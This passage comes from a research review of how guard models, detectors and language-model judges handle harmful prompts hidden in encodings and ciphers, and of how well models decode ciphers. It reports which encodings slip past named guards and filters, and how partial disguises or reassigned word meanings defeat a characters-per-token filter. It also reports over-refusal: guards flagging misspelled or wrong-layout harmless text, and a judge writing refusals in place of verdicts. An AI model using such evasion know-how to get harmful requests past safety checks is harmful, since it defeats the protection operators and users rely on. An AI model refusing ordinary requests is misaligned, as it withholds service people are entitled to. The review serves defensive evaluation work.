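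The two studies disagree more sharply about numeric codes. Bassani and Sanchez found that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 29% of harmful prompts and 48% of harmless ones when numbers replaced the letters. With a nearly identical encoding, Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that the same model blocked none of the 100 harmful prompts. The studies used different introductions and prompts, and possibly different separators between the numbers. If such details can determine whether the model reacts to the format, a false alarm rate measured with one presentation may not apply to another.

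### When a guard passes what it has read

Measuring discrimination cannot show why a guard passes everything. The guard may have failed to decode the text, or it may have decoded the harmful content and still returned "safe". More training on verdicts could fix the second problem but would do little for the first.

To separate them, Zhang, Feng and colleagues looked at the internal states of two guards, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard, on prompts in 19 encodings. They trained an activation probe, a small classifier that takes in the guard's internal numbers instead of the text, to tell harmful plain-English prompts from harmless ones. They then applied it to the encoded prompts without retraining.

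On one shift cipher, the probe was almost certainly responding to surface features, the same weakness as in the classifiers it was supposed to explain. It seemed to show that Llama Guard had recognised 77% of harmful prompts while blocking none, but the general model from which Meta built Llama Guard could not decode that cipher at all. After corrections for length and for prompts already given to the probe in plain text, readings on most encodings, including all the ciphers, were no longer usable.

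The clearest remaining result was for text with invisible characters between the letters. About 8 in 100 harmful prompts got past Llama Guard, and about 7 in 100 got past WildGuard, even though the probe detected harmful content in them. The question is still open for ciphers.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, where a guard blocks a prompt without any sign of having read it. On the encodings where the probe worked, this happened to at most 1 in 100 harmful prompts, and they conclude that there is little evidence of a pure format detector in either guard. But that figure comes from a lenient setting of the probe, which counts more prompts as read. The figure rose to between 7 and 26 in 100 with a stricter setting and the correction for familiar prompts, so the low figure is not settled.

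### Counting characters per token

Some filters detect strange formats on purpose. Zychlinski and Kainan propose one that never tries to decode anything. It uses the fact that a tokenizer breaks unfamiliar strings into short pieces, and calculates a single number:

characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

The filter treats text as encoded if it has fewer characters per token than a set threshold. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the paper's 613-character example has 4.8 characters per token in plain English and 2.1 after the shift cipher. The best threshold for that tokenizer was 2.92, so the filter passes the original and flags the encoded version. A passage of that length would be flagged at 210 tokens or more. The check adds almost no computation, because a language model has to tokenize the text anyway.

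Zychlinski and Kainan tested it on about 20,000 English prompts, each in its original form and in five disguises: base64, a shift cipher, leetspeak, binary and reversed text. Accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer. They chose each threshold using the same prompts, so accuracy on new text could be somewhat lower.

Their figures also allow an estimate of the false alarm rate. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for each of four disguises, which suggests that the filter wrongly flagged the same ordinary prompts each time. An error rate of 0.4% on 39,632 texts is about 160 errors, or 0.8% of the 19,816 ordinary prompts. That would be 8,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests, compared with 500 flags per million from Cunningham and colleagues' final system.

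High accuracy here means that the filter recognises encoding well. Zychlinski and Kainan made their disguised prompts mostly from ordinary instructions, so nearly every correct detection was a harmless request in disguise. By design, the filter has almost no ability to tell harmful encoded requests from harmless ones.

Ordinary text in some languages, such as Chinese and Arabic, also has few characters per token, and the filter separated it poorly from disguised English. Zychlinski and Kainan address this with a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. Decoding each token separately and adding up the lengths then gives a total greater than the length of the original text. For English, base64 and leetspeak, the two lengths are equal. An operator can use the difference to exempt other scripts, but the exemption would presumably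 also cover a cipher written in Chinese or Arabic, a case Zychlinski and Kainan leave aside.

The second tokenizer does not help with languages that use the Latin alphabet but are rare in the training data, such as Somali. Words in these languages may break into short pieces, much as enciphered text does. Serial numbers, web addresses containing long codes, and program code full of brackets and one-letter names could also fall below the threshold. The tests did not include a separate set of any of these.

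The filter can also miss a partial disguise. A 60-character request that normally needs 12 tokens has 5 characters per token. If leetspeak turns one keyword from one token into six, the request has 17 tokens and 3.5 characters per token, still well above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest checking a few tokens at a time in a sliding window. This finds short disguised passages, but an order number in a complaint to a shop would look much the same. A code that gives ordinary English words new meanings doesn't change the token count, so this method would miss it.

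### The argument over blocking unreadable text

An operator could block everything that its classifier cannot read. A "safe" verdict on such text is a guess, and the operator then depends on the generator to refuse harmful requests. People have little reason to write harmless requests in ROT13, so this policy may block few of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues mention this argument without taking a side, and Bassani and Sanchez also allow that users may have no interest in disguising safe requests.

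The strength of the argument depends on how many encoded requests are harmful. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are encoded and 20 of those are harmful. Blocking all 1,000 stops the 20 but also rejects 980 harmless requests, about twice as many requests as Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged in total. The same rule would look much better if 500 of the 1,000 were harmful. Neither paper gives these counts for real traffic.

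Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* that operators cannot block all ciphers and encodings because harmless uses are routine. Developers debug encoding problems, students learn cryptography, contestants solve security puzzles, and multilingual users move words between alphabets. The paper is about getting past guards, so the claim supports its own case, but the examples are realistic. Some of these users could resend their request in plain text, but a developer asking why a base64 string decodes incorrectly has to include the string.

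A rule against odd text also flags messages from people who aren't encoding anything. Bassani and Sanchez put one typing error into each keyword of their harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 3% of the prompts when they were spelled correctly and 40% to 62% when they contained errors, depending on the kind of error. The 8B version flagged 7% to 27% of the misspelled prompts. Such errors are common among people who have dyslexia, write in a second language or type quickly on a phone.

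Oblakov and colleagues found a similar problem with text typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Russian speakers produce such text by accident when they forget to switch from the English layout, and it looks like a cipher. The HiveTrace guard flagged 26.2% of harmless requests in this form, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones, even though its training data included harmless examples altered in the same way.

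Flagging a strange format harms speakers of a rare language more than puzzle solvers, who lose only one answer. Those speakers may have no other way to phrase the request, so they could lose access to the whole service.

An operator can use a low-compute check, such as characters per token, to flag unusual messages. Rather than block them, it can send them to a more capable model, as Roblox does with uncertain cases. A false alarm then adds some computing time and a short delay instead of causing a refusal. This protects the generator only if the more capable model can interpret the message.

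## How language models decode ciphers and invented languages

Researchers can test a model's decoding separately from its safety judgments by encoding a harmless word or sentence and asking the model for the original. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, August 2026) gave models from seven developers single enciphered words along with the rule for decoding them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 decoded every word, and the best models from Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek decoded 99%. Three years earlier, GPT-4 decoded only 2% of sentences in which every letter had been shifted two places along the alphabet.

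### Recall, written steps and code

A model can recall an encoding from its training, work through the letters in writing, or run a program.

A model can decode encodings that are common online by recall. For example, "Gur" is "the" in ROT13, and a model can learn it like a foreign word if it appears often enough in the training data. Base64 also splits into regular four-character pieces. The string YmFrZSBhIGNha2U= splits into YmFr, ZSBh, IGNh and a2U=, which stand for "bak", "e a", " ca" and "ke". A model that has learned many such pairs can decode the string without arithmetic.

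For a less familiar cipher, the model has to apply the rule to each letter. With the letters numbered from a = 0 to z = 25, decoding ROT13 means subtracting 13, and adding 26 if the result is negative. For "onxr n pnxr", the steps are:

- o is 14, and 14 − 13 = 1, which is b.
- n is 13, and 13 − 13 = 0, which is a.
- x is 23, and 23 − 13 = 10, which is k.
- r is 17, and 17 − 13 = 4, which is e.

That gives "bake", and the n standing alone gives "a". The only new letter in the last word is p, which is 15. Subtracting 13 gives 2, which is c, so the message is "bake a cake".

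Writing the steps down helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Written steps spread the work over many tokens, and the model can use each decoded letter in later steps. Longer messages are still more likely to contain a mistake. If a model gets each letter right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it decodes all nine letters of this message correctly 91% of the time. It would decode a 134-letter message without error 26% of the time.

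Decoding base64 takes more work per letter. Y, m, F and r are numbers 24, 38, 5 and 43 in the base64 list, or 011000, 100110, 000101 and 101011 in binary. Joined and cut into groups of eight, these digits become 01100010, 01100001 and 01101011. Those are 98, 97 and 107, the ASCII codes for b, a and k.

A program can do such conversions exactly, whatever the length of the message. The model writes a few lines of code, another system runs them, and the model receives the result. The model can still choose the wrong encoding or key, or miscopy the string into the program. It also needs a system that runs code, which a safety classifier may not have. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses ciphers to test whether models can tell when they need a tool. It rates ROT13 and short words in Morse code as easy, other letter shifts as medium, and made-up letter mappings as hard.

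### How tokens hide letters

To decode a cipher letter by letter, a model has to identify the letters in its input, and tokens can hide them. A tokenizer might split "onxr" into "on" and "xr" and give the model a number for each. The number for "on" doesn't show that the token contains an o and an n. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives tokens as the reason language models could not, until recently, count the r's in "strawberry".

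Models can learn how their tokens are spelled from the training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words. But ciphertext consists mostly of fragments that are not words. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict which letters a string contained from the internal state of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The internal state held the most information about the letters of normal words, less about those of misspelled words and the least about those of random strings, which are the closest of the three to ciphertext.

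Putting letters back together is a separate skill. Hou and colleagues asked models to write out a word one letter at a time, as someone would type it, and to reconstruct a text from a record of keystrokes. GPT-4 got 90% right on the first task and none on the second. GPT-5, which reasons in writing before it answers, got 99% and 100%. Reasoning models often got around the token problem by first listing the characters one by one.

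Text split into single letters can therefore be easier for a reasoning model than text in larger fragments, because the model does not have to recall any spellings. The model may not need to write out its steps when the letters are in their normal order. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) examined three models given ordinary text with each character as a separate token. The models internally rebuilt representations of whole words and used them to understand the text. This probably also helps them read letters separated by spaces, although the experiment did not add spaces.

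### GPT-4 and the common shifts

Early results on shift ciphers show how well models can decode from recall alone. McCoy and colleagues enciphered 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible shifts. They gave the models the shift and one worked example, but did not ask for written steps. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three, 51% with a shift of 13 (ROT13) and less than 3% with any other shift. The older GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the ROT13 sentences and none of the others.

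GPT-4 seems to have been recalling common ciphers rather than carrying out a general method, which would make a shift of two no harder than a shift of three. The most common shifts in a large collection of web text were one, three and thirteen. Websites often use a shift of one as a first example, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and forum users hide spoilers with ROT13, a shift of thirteen.

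*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) then tested how much written reasoning helps. The test used seven-letter strings of exactly two tokens, some of them common words and some nonsense. Without written steps, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter at a time, its average score rose to 32%. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle.

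GPT-4's accuracy fell as the cipher's shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered as the shift approached 25. This fits a model that decodes a shift of n by moving each letter in the shorter direction, which takes min(n, 26 − n) places. For example, moving back 25 places gives the same letter as moving forward one. GPT-4 sometimes moved a letter n places in the wrong direction.

ROT13 moves letters further than any other shift, counting in the shorter direction, yet GPT-4 did best on it. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. It may also help that moving 13 places forward or backward gives the same letter, so a model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer.

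Writing out each decoded letter was important to GPT-4's accuracy. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy dropped to about what it had been without any steps, even when the instructions told it to think of the correct letter silently. Later models may be able to do more of the decoding without writing it down.

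### Decoding into a likelier sentence

A model that is unsure of some letters tends to fill them in with whatever makes an ordinary sentence. McCoy and colleagues describe this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) measures how well a candidate sentence fits the ciphertext, and P(output) measures how common the sentence is in general. For a perfect decoder, only one sentence fits, so it doesn't matter how common that sentence is. An imperfect decoder gives some weight to several sentences, so how common each one is affects which it chooses. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's errors follow this pattern, not that the model performs this calculation.

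Suppose the ciphertext is "onxr n pnir", which decodes to "bake a cave". A model might give "bake a cave" a fit of 0.9 and "bake a cake" a fit of 0.05. If "bake a cake" is 100 times as common, multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 for "bake a cave" and 5 for "bake a cake", so the model answers "bake a cake" about 85% of the time. Decoding the letters more carefully might cut the fit of "bake a cake" to 0.0005, and the model would then choose it only about 5% of the time.

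GPT-4 followed this pattern on ROT13, decoding 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of shuffled, unlikely words. McCoy and colleagues also changed one word in each ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling. GPT-4 produced the more likely word more often than the correct one. For example, it decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility".

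With unfamiliar shifts, some answers had almost nothing to do with the message. When a sentence about a university professor was enciphered with a shift of ten, GPT-4 returned the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Words from the instructions also appeared in the answers, so "This decision" became "This decryption". *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* includes an example with a similar error. It gives "CIPHER" as the solution to NWTPYE with a shift of 11, but moving each letter back 11 places gives "CLIENT".

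Writing out the steps did not prevent this. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answers. The table shows how many out of 100 were correct in each case.

| Shift | Hidden text | Letters in the steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common words | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21 | 8 |
| 13 | Common words | 16 | 70 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 16 | 26 |

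When decoding common words, GPT-4 often wrote wrong letters but still gave the right answer. It worked out the right letters 21 times for nonsense words shifted by four places, but gave a wrong final answer in 14 of those cases. For example, a model that has correctly written S, T, A and Z may still answer "STAY".

A fluent answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has decoded the message correctly, and anyone who relies on it may be judging text the sender never wrote. Encoding the answer again and comparing it with the original message can reveal an error. If the original was "onxr n pnir" in ROT13, for example, "bake a cake" is wrong because it encodes to "onxr n pnxr".

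### Longer messages and unnamed ciphers

A real message may be much longer than one word and may not name its cipher. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models under both conditions, using nine ciphers and 262 texts that averaged 134 characters. The models had to infer each cipher's rule from three pairs of plain and enciphered text. An answer counted only if every character was correct.

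The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 45% of the problems, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 41%. Most of the ordinary chat models solved fewer than 10%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83% on ROT13. No model scored above 8% on the Vigenère cipher, which uses a keyword to set the shift for each letter in turn.

When Li and colleagues used texts of about 180 characters instead of about 70, o1's score fell from 48% to 34%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 49% to 48%. They also added noise to the 40 most predictable texts so that models could no longer guess the ending from the beginning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25%, so some of its success on the clean texts had evidently come from guessing. The models also sometimes replaced a word with a synonym, which a letter-by-letter decoder could not do.

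Naming the cipher raised the score of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 by 32 points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 5. Much of R1's difficulty had been working out which rule to apply.

Exact matching is a strict standard because a safety verdict depends on the meaning, not on every character. Hou and colleagues also measured similarity as 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character edits between the answer and the correct text, and L is the length of the longer one. "Bake a cave" scores 0.91 against "bake a cake". On a mixed set of encoding and decoding tasks in Morse code and shift ciphers, GPT-5 got 40% exactly right, but its average similarity was 0.96, so most of its wrong answers must have been close to the correct text. A single wrong letter can still change the meaning, as with "cave" and "cake".

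More reasoning helped on the same tasks but used many more tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini got 14% exactly right at its low reasoning setting, averaging 3,404 tokens per answer, and 38% at its high setting, averaging 24,118. Small models got nothing exactly right, with or without written reasoning. Longer reasoning can also make a small model less accurate. Hou and colleagues made a seven-billion-parameter model use a set number of reasoning tokens while it converted genetic sequences by a fixed rule. Its accuracy peaked at around 2,000 tokens, then fell as it began to reconsider correct steps.

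Decoding look-alike characters, such as α for a, took much less reasoning. GPT-4 restored 79% of such texts exactly without a separate reasoning stage, and GPT-5 restored 91%. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters restored only 12% exactly, but its average similarity was 0.94, so it recovered most of the text. The texts included both harmful and harmless prompts, but the models only had to correct the characters.

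### Where current models stand

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues' test uses short words, but its rules are more varied than a simple shift. One rule reverses the alphabet, which turns "cake" into "xzpv". Others multiply each letter's number before adding to it, or change the shift according to each letter's position. The hidden words can contain deliberate misspellings, so a model that substitutes a more likely word gets them wrong. The models had no tools and a five-minute limit. The table shows average scores from the second half of August 2026.

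| Model | Developer | Words decoded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 99% |
| Qwen 3.8 | Alibaba | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 2% |

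Claude Fable 5's low score is probably weak evidence of how well it can decode. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues marked any answer with extra text as wrong, even if it contained the right word, and Anthropic's models often added their reasoning. GPT-5.4 Mini's 11% is better evidence that some small models still decode poorly, which matters because developers often choose small models as classifiers. But at least one cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 99%.

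The set has only ten cipher tasks, and the more expensive models attempted them only a few times. The scores show that leading models can now carry out letter-by-letter work almost without error, even with rules that are rare online. But each task states the rule, so the scores do not measure how often the same models would decode a paragraph in an unnamed cipher.

Identifying a cipher can be much harder than applying a known rule. *ACTS* (2026) tests whether models can name the cipher used to encrypt a file. Accuracy was 71.7% when the models received metadata and 30.8% when they did not. Requiring the models to write out their reasoning changed their explanations but did not improve their answers. The difficulty matters less for base64, which has a recognisable format, and for shift ciphers, where a model can try each possible shift.

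When the scheme is known, the strongest models can do far more than decode a classical cipher. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) has 191 tasks that involve attacking real cryptographic schemes, most of them from competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. The five models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos 5, solved a large majority of the first-tier tasks. On those tasks, they failed more often at implementing an attack than at devising one. Mythos 5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a previously unreported attack that recovers the full key of the encryption scheme SpoC.

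### Learning new words from the conversation

To decode a phrase in an invented language, such as "zelp u morrit", the model has to use in-context learning, which means picking up a task or vocabulary from the prompt without any change to its weights. Neither arithmetic nor code can recover the phrase's meaning.

*ICL CIPHERS* (2025) measures this ability by substituting words. Each prompt contains inputs with their correct labels, and a fixed mapping replaces tokens in the inputs with others from the model's vocabulary, though it can leave some unchanged. Suppose the mapping turns "cake" into "river" and the task is to sort sentences into cooking and travel. The prompt might include "I baked a river" with the label "cooking". To label a new sentence about a "river", the model has to pick up the new meaning or rely on the surrounding words. It also has to set aside the ordinary meaning of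 "river", which it would not have to do with an invented word like "morrit".

Such a code is readable only if each replacement stands for one thing. If "river" replaced both "cake" and "bread", no number of examples would show which one it stood for in a new message.

Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a benchmark by Tanzer and colleagues (2024), extends the test to an entire language. Models must translate between English and Kalamang, which has virtually no presence on the web, so they can have learned very little of it in training. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the model receives a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences. A medium-length version of the book has about 50,000 tokens and contains an overview chapter, the full word list and a table of morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. *SIEVE* (2026) used this version and had to extend its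 model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, to test learning from the prompt. LeanGuard's 512-token limit would cover about 1% of this version of the book.

Learning a language from a prompt is a different ability from codebreaking. *Rashid* (2026) applies ciphers to real languages so that a model cannot use what it already knows about them. To check whether the model was simply undoing the cipher, the researchers asked it to decipher the text before translating it. The model failed, consistently guessing English when the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. It often translated the word meanings in the prompt into the language it had guessed instead of working on the ciphertext. The researchers conclude that any success at translation came from learning the language as presented, not from recovering the language underneath.

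### What a reader must have seen

A reader without the key to a scrambled alphabet needs enough ciphertext to rule out other solutions. "Onxr n pnxr" is too short. If any letter can stand for any other, it could be "bake a cake", "make a cake" or "name a game", which all have the same pattern of repeated letters.

Claude Shannon's 1949 theory of secrecy gives an estimate of how much ciphertext is needed to make the solution unique. The 4 × 10^26 possible keys amount to about 88 bits of uncertainty. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits of information, but in English it carries only about 1.5 because the language is so predictable. Each letter of ciphertext therefore removes about 3.2 bits of uncertainty, so the estimate is 88 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters. In practice a solver usually needs more, because a unique solution can still be hard to find.

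To decode an invented vocabulary, a reader needs a link to something it already understands, such as a definition or a translated example. More text does not help in the same way, because even a thousand sentences in an unknown language would show which words occur together but not which one means "cake". One translated sentence may not be enough either, because the word order could differ from English. If "zelp u morrit" means "bake a cake" and "zelp u dorn" means "bake a pie", a reader can conclude that "morrit" is "cake" and "dorn" is "pie", but still cannot be sure which of "zelp" and "u" means "bake".

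Surrounding English can also help a reader work out what an invented word means. "Put the morrit in the oven for forty minutes" suggests that a morrit is something people bake, even to a reader who has never seen a definition. "Zelp u morrit" gives no such clue because the other words are unfamiliar too. If a user first defines "morrit" as "cake" and later changes it to "bread", a reader that has seen only the first definition will decode every later use of the word into fluent but incorrect English.

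## Whether language-model judges catch what surface classifiers miss

A model that decodes a message on request may not decode it when its only task is to give a safety verdict. A judge often gets no hint that a text is encoded, and many operators limit its reply to a word or a digit, so it can't work through the decoding in writing. In the broadest test under these conditions, the best general models flagged over 90% of harmful requests in common encodings and almost none of the harmless ones. The specialised detectors barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and several general models did little better.

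### Verdicts of one digit

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) uses BELLS, an earlier benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, to compare five detectors on the market with six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The detectors were Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, Meta's Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo. NeMo passes each prompt to GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions, so it is closer to a judge than to a surface classifier. The general models had to output 1 for a harmful prompt or 0 for a benign one, with no explanation, so the test measures what a model recognises without writing out its reasoning.

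BELLS has 4,165 disguised harmful prompts. Most (3,557) put the request inside a story or a role, and another model produced 60 by repeated refinement. The other 548 have altered text, such as base64, ROT13, inserted symbols or reversed letters. Mariaccia and colleagues report that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard recognised some elaborate jailbreaks but failed on simple changes such as base64. They conclude that detecting misuse depends more on a model's general abilities than on specialised training.

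The columns for plain and disguised harmful prompts appear to be swapped in the main results table. The table gives LLM Guard a detection rate of 79.9% on plain prompts and 0.2% on disguised ones, but in the breakdown by type of harm, LLM Guard caught only between 0% and 3.3% of plain prompts. Lakera Guard's average over the eleven types of harm is 66.5%, the same figure that the main table lists for disguised prompts.

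With the columns swapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 89.6% of disguised prompts and GPT-4 caught 86.8%. The detectors LLM Guard, NeMo and Lakera Guard each caught 77% to 80%, more than Mistral Large (64.4%) and DeepSeek V3 (60.5%). The general models' advantage over the detectors was therefore less uniform on disguised prompts than in the paper's ranking, which also counts plain harmful prompts and false alarms.

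The rates for altered text appear only in a chart, but the scoring formula sets a lower limit on them. It weights the three kinds of disguise as follows:

overall detection = 0.698 × stories and roles + 0.192 × altered text + 0.110 × model-written prompts

A system that caught every prompt of the other two kinds but no altered prompts would score 0.808. GPT-4 scored 0.868, so it must have caught at least (0.868 − 0.808) ÷ 0.192, or 31%, of the altered prompts. The minimum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 46%. The true rates were probably much higher, because the general models did poorly on the model-written prompts. LLM Guard could have earned its score of 0.799 without catching any altered prompts.

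These results don't show whether the judges separated harmful from harmless encoded text. Mariaccia and colleagues calculated the false alarm rate on plain harmless prompts and excluded disguised ones, because they think a jailbreak wrapper makes even a harmless query ambiguous. That is reasonable for a prompt that tells a model to play a character without ethics, but less convincing for base64, since encoding a cake recipe doesn't make it ambiguous.

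In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had itself classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking for a verdict separately from the answer could therefore stop some requests that the generator would answer, even if the judge is no better than the generator at recognizing harmful requests.

### Encoded requests with harmless controls

The successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), adds the missing controls. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers, 19 of them on jailbreaks. Those 19 were 14 general models and five detectors trained to spot jailbreaks or injected instructions: Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, PIGuard and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. *BELLS-O* tested guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard only on plain text. The best evidence on how guard models handle ciphers is still Bassani and Sanchez's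 study, in which most could not separate harmful from harmless requests.

For the encoding test, Waibl and colleagues took 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests and put each into one of several encodings, assigned in rotation. The encodings they list are base64, ROT13, leetspeak, Morse code and Braille. The general models had to answer with a single 1 or 0. If a model's reasoning was adjustable, the researchers turned it off or set it to the lowest level, because these models were already the slower class of system and reasoning would have slowed them further.

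They also tested the same requests in other formats. One wrapped the request in JSON, XML or Markdown, which label data and text, and some of these wrappers also contained fake policy instructions. Another was ASCII art, which draws words with keyboard characters. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of harmful requests flagged, then the percentage of harmless requests flagged. The discrimination column is calculated from the encoding results.

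| System | Encodings | Discrimination | Structured wrappers | ASCII art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9 / 0 | 0.94 | 96.5 / 48 | 11.6 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.4 / 0 | 0.93 | 98.2 / 71 | 18.9 / 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 93.6 / 2.3 | 0.91 | 97.6 / 59 | 8.6 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.3 / 0 | 0.91 | 96.6 / 46 | 8.2 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.5 / 2 | 0.90 | 94.7 / 25 | 21.3 / 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.9 / 0 | 0.74 | 91.3 / 46.3 | 5.0 / 0 |
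| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.8 / 0 | 0.68 | 81.0 / 6 | 6.8 / 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 94.4 / 27 | 0.67 | 93.4 / 16 | 43.7 / 24 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52.7 / 7 | 0.46 | 97.3 / 41 | 5.7 / 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 / 1 | 0.28 | 92.9 / 1 | 7.9 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9 / 81 | 0.17 | 88.5 / 27 | 44.4 / 33.3 |
| Lakera Guard (detector) | 75.0 / 58 | 0.17 | 100 / 100 | 43.1 / 44 |
| Ministral 3B | 77.7 / 66 | 0.12 | 99.7 / 78 | 14.2 / 21 |
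| LLM Guard (detector) | 54.7 / 43 | 0.12 | 89.4 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.5 / 91.9 | 0.08 | 96.0 / 20 | 39.8 / 27.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 30.2 / 24 | 0.06 | 96.8 / 48 | 0.5 / 1 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 79.5 / 79 | 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 90.0 / 88 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M (detector) | 0 / 0 | 0 | 52.9 / 37 | 0 / 0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M (detector) | 0 / 0 | 0 | 38.2 / 33 | 0 / 0 |

On encoded requests, the median discrimination was 0.68 for the general models and 0.01 for the detectors. PIGuard flagged about four in five encoded requests whether or not they were harmful, and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised no false alarms but caught fewer harmful requests than PIGuard, so it would have ranked below PIGuard in a test without harmless requests.

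GPT-5.2 missed so few harmful requests that we can estimate a minimum catch rate for each encoding, even though the table pools all five. If the researchers divided the harmful requests evenly, each encoding had 124. GPT-5.2 missed 38, so even if every miss was in the same encoding, it still caught 86 of those 124, or 69%. It raised no false alarms on the 100 harmless requests, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be up to about 4%.

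Waibl and colleagues chose everyday, clearly benign questions as the harmless requests. A judge could therefore score well by recognising a few alarming words in each encoded request without following whole sentences. Encoded harmless questions about medication doses or computer security would be a harder test. The researchers also ran the jailbreak tests only once.

### When Claude was the judge

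The two Claude Sonnet models have the highest detection rates on encodings and also the most false alarms. These figures probably reflect both the models and Anthropic's own safety classifiers. When the classifiers stopped a reply, Waibl and colleagues counted it as a verdict of "harmful", since the stop is a judgment about the content.

Excluding those stops lowers Sonnet 4.6's average false alarm rate on jailbreak-shaped requests from 14.4% to 3.5%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 25.6% to 14.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no such stops and flagged none of the harmless encoded requests. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's classifiers, not the Sonnet models, blocked most of the harmless encoded text, but this is an inference because the researchers do not break the stops down by format. It would fit with Sharma and colleagues' decision to train their input classifier to block attempts at coded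 communication.

Across all the jailbreak and injection tests, 24.9% of replies from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contained no usable verdict, mostly because the model wrote a refusal instead of the digit. Waibl and colleagues excluded those replies, so its 73.9% detection rate covers only the requests it classified. An operator could treat a refusal as a block, but would then need to know how often the model refuses to classify harmless text.

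### Wrappers and ASCII art

The general models' advantage shrank when the request was readable but placed inside a structured wrapper. Their median detection rate was 96.2%, but their median false alarm rate was 43.5%. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on encoded requests but flagged 48% of harmless requests in wrappers. Some of these false alarms are understandable, because a wrapper that tries to cancel a model's safety rules looks suspicious whatever it contains. But accurate judgment was still possible, since GPT-5 mini had a 92.9% detection rate with 1% false alarms.

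Lakera Guard and PIGuard flagged every wrapped request, harmful or not. Across all formats and the three jailbreak datasets that include harmless requests, the median false alarm rate was 50.4% for the detectors and 14.2% for the general models. On encodings alone, the medians were 43.0% and 2.1%. Most of the general models' false alarms therefore came from other formats, including wrappers and fictional scenarios.

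Nearly every system failed on ASCII art. The detectors had a higher median detection rate than the general models (43.1% against 10.1%), but also a much higher median false alarm rate (44.0% against 0.5%). LLM Guard flagged all 720 requests, and PIGuard flagged about nine in ten of both the harmful and harmless requests. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest discrimination, at only about 0.20.

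ASCII art is probably difficult for language models because they read text as a single sequence. When a letter is drawn over five lines, its top stroke comes much earlier in that sequence than its bottom stroke, with pieces of other letters in between. To recognise the letter, the model has to line up characters by their position on the page, which the tokens do not directly show.

### Instructions, delay and price

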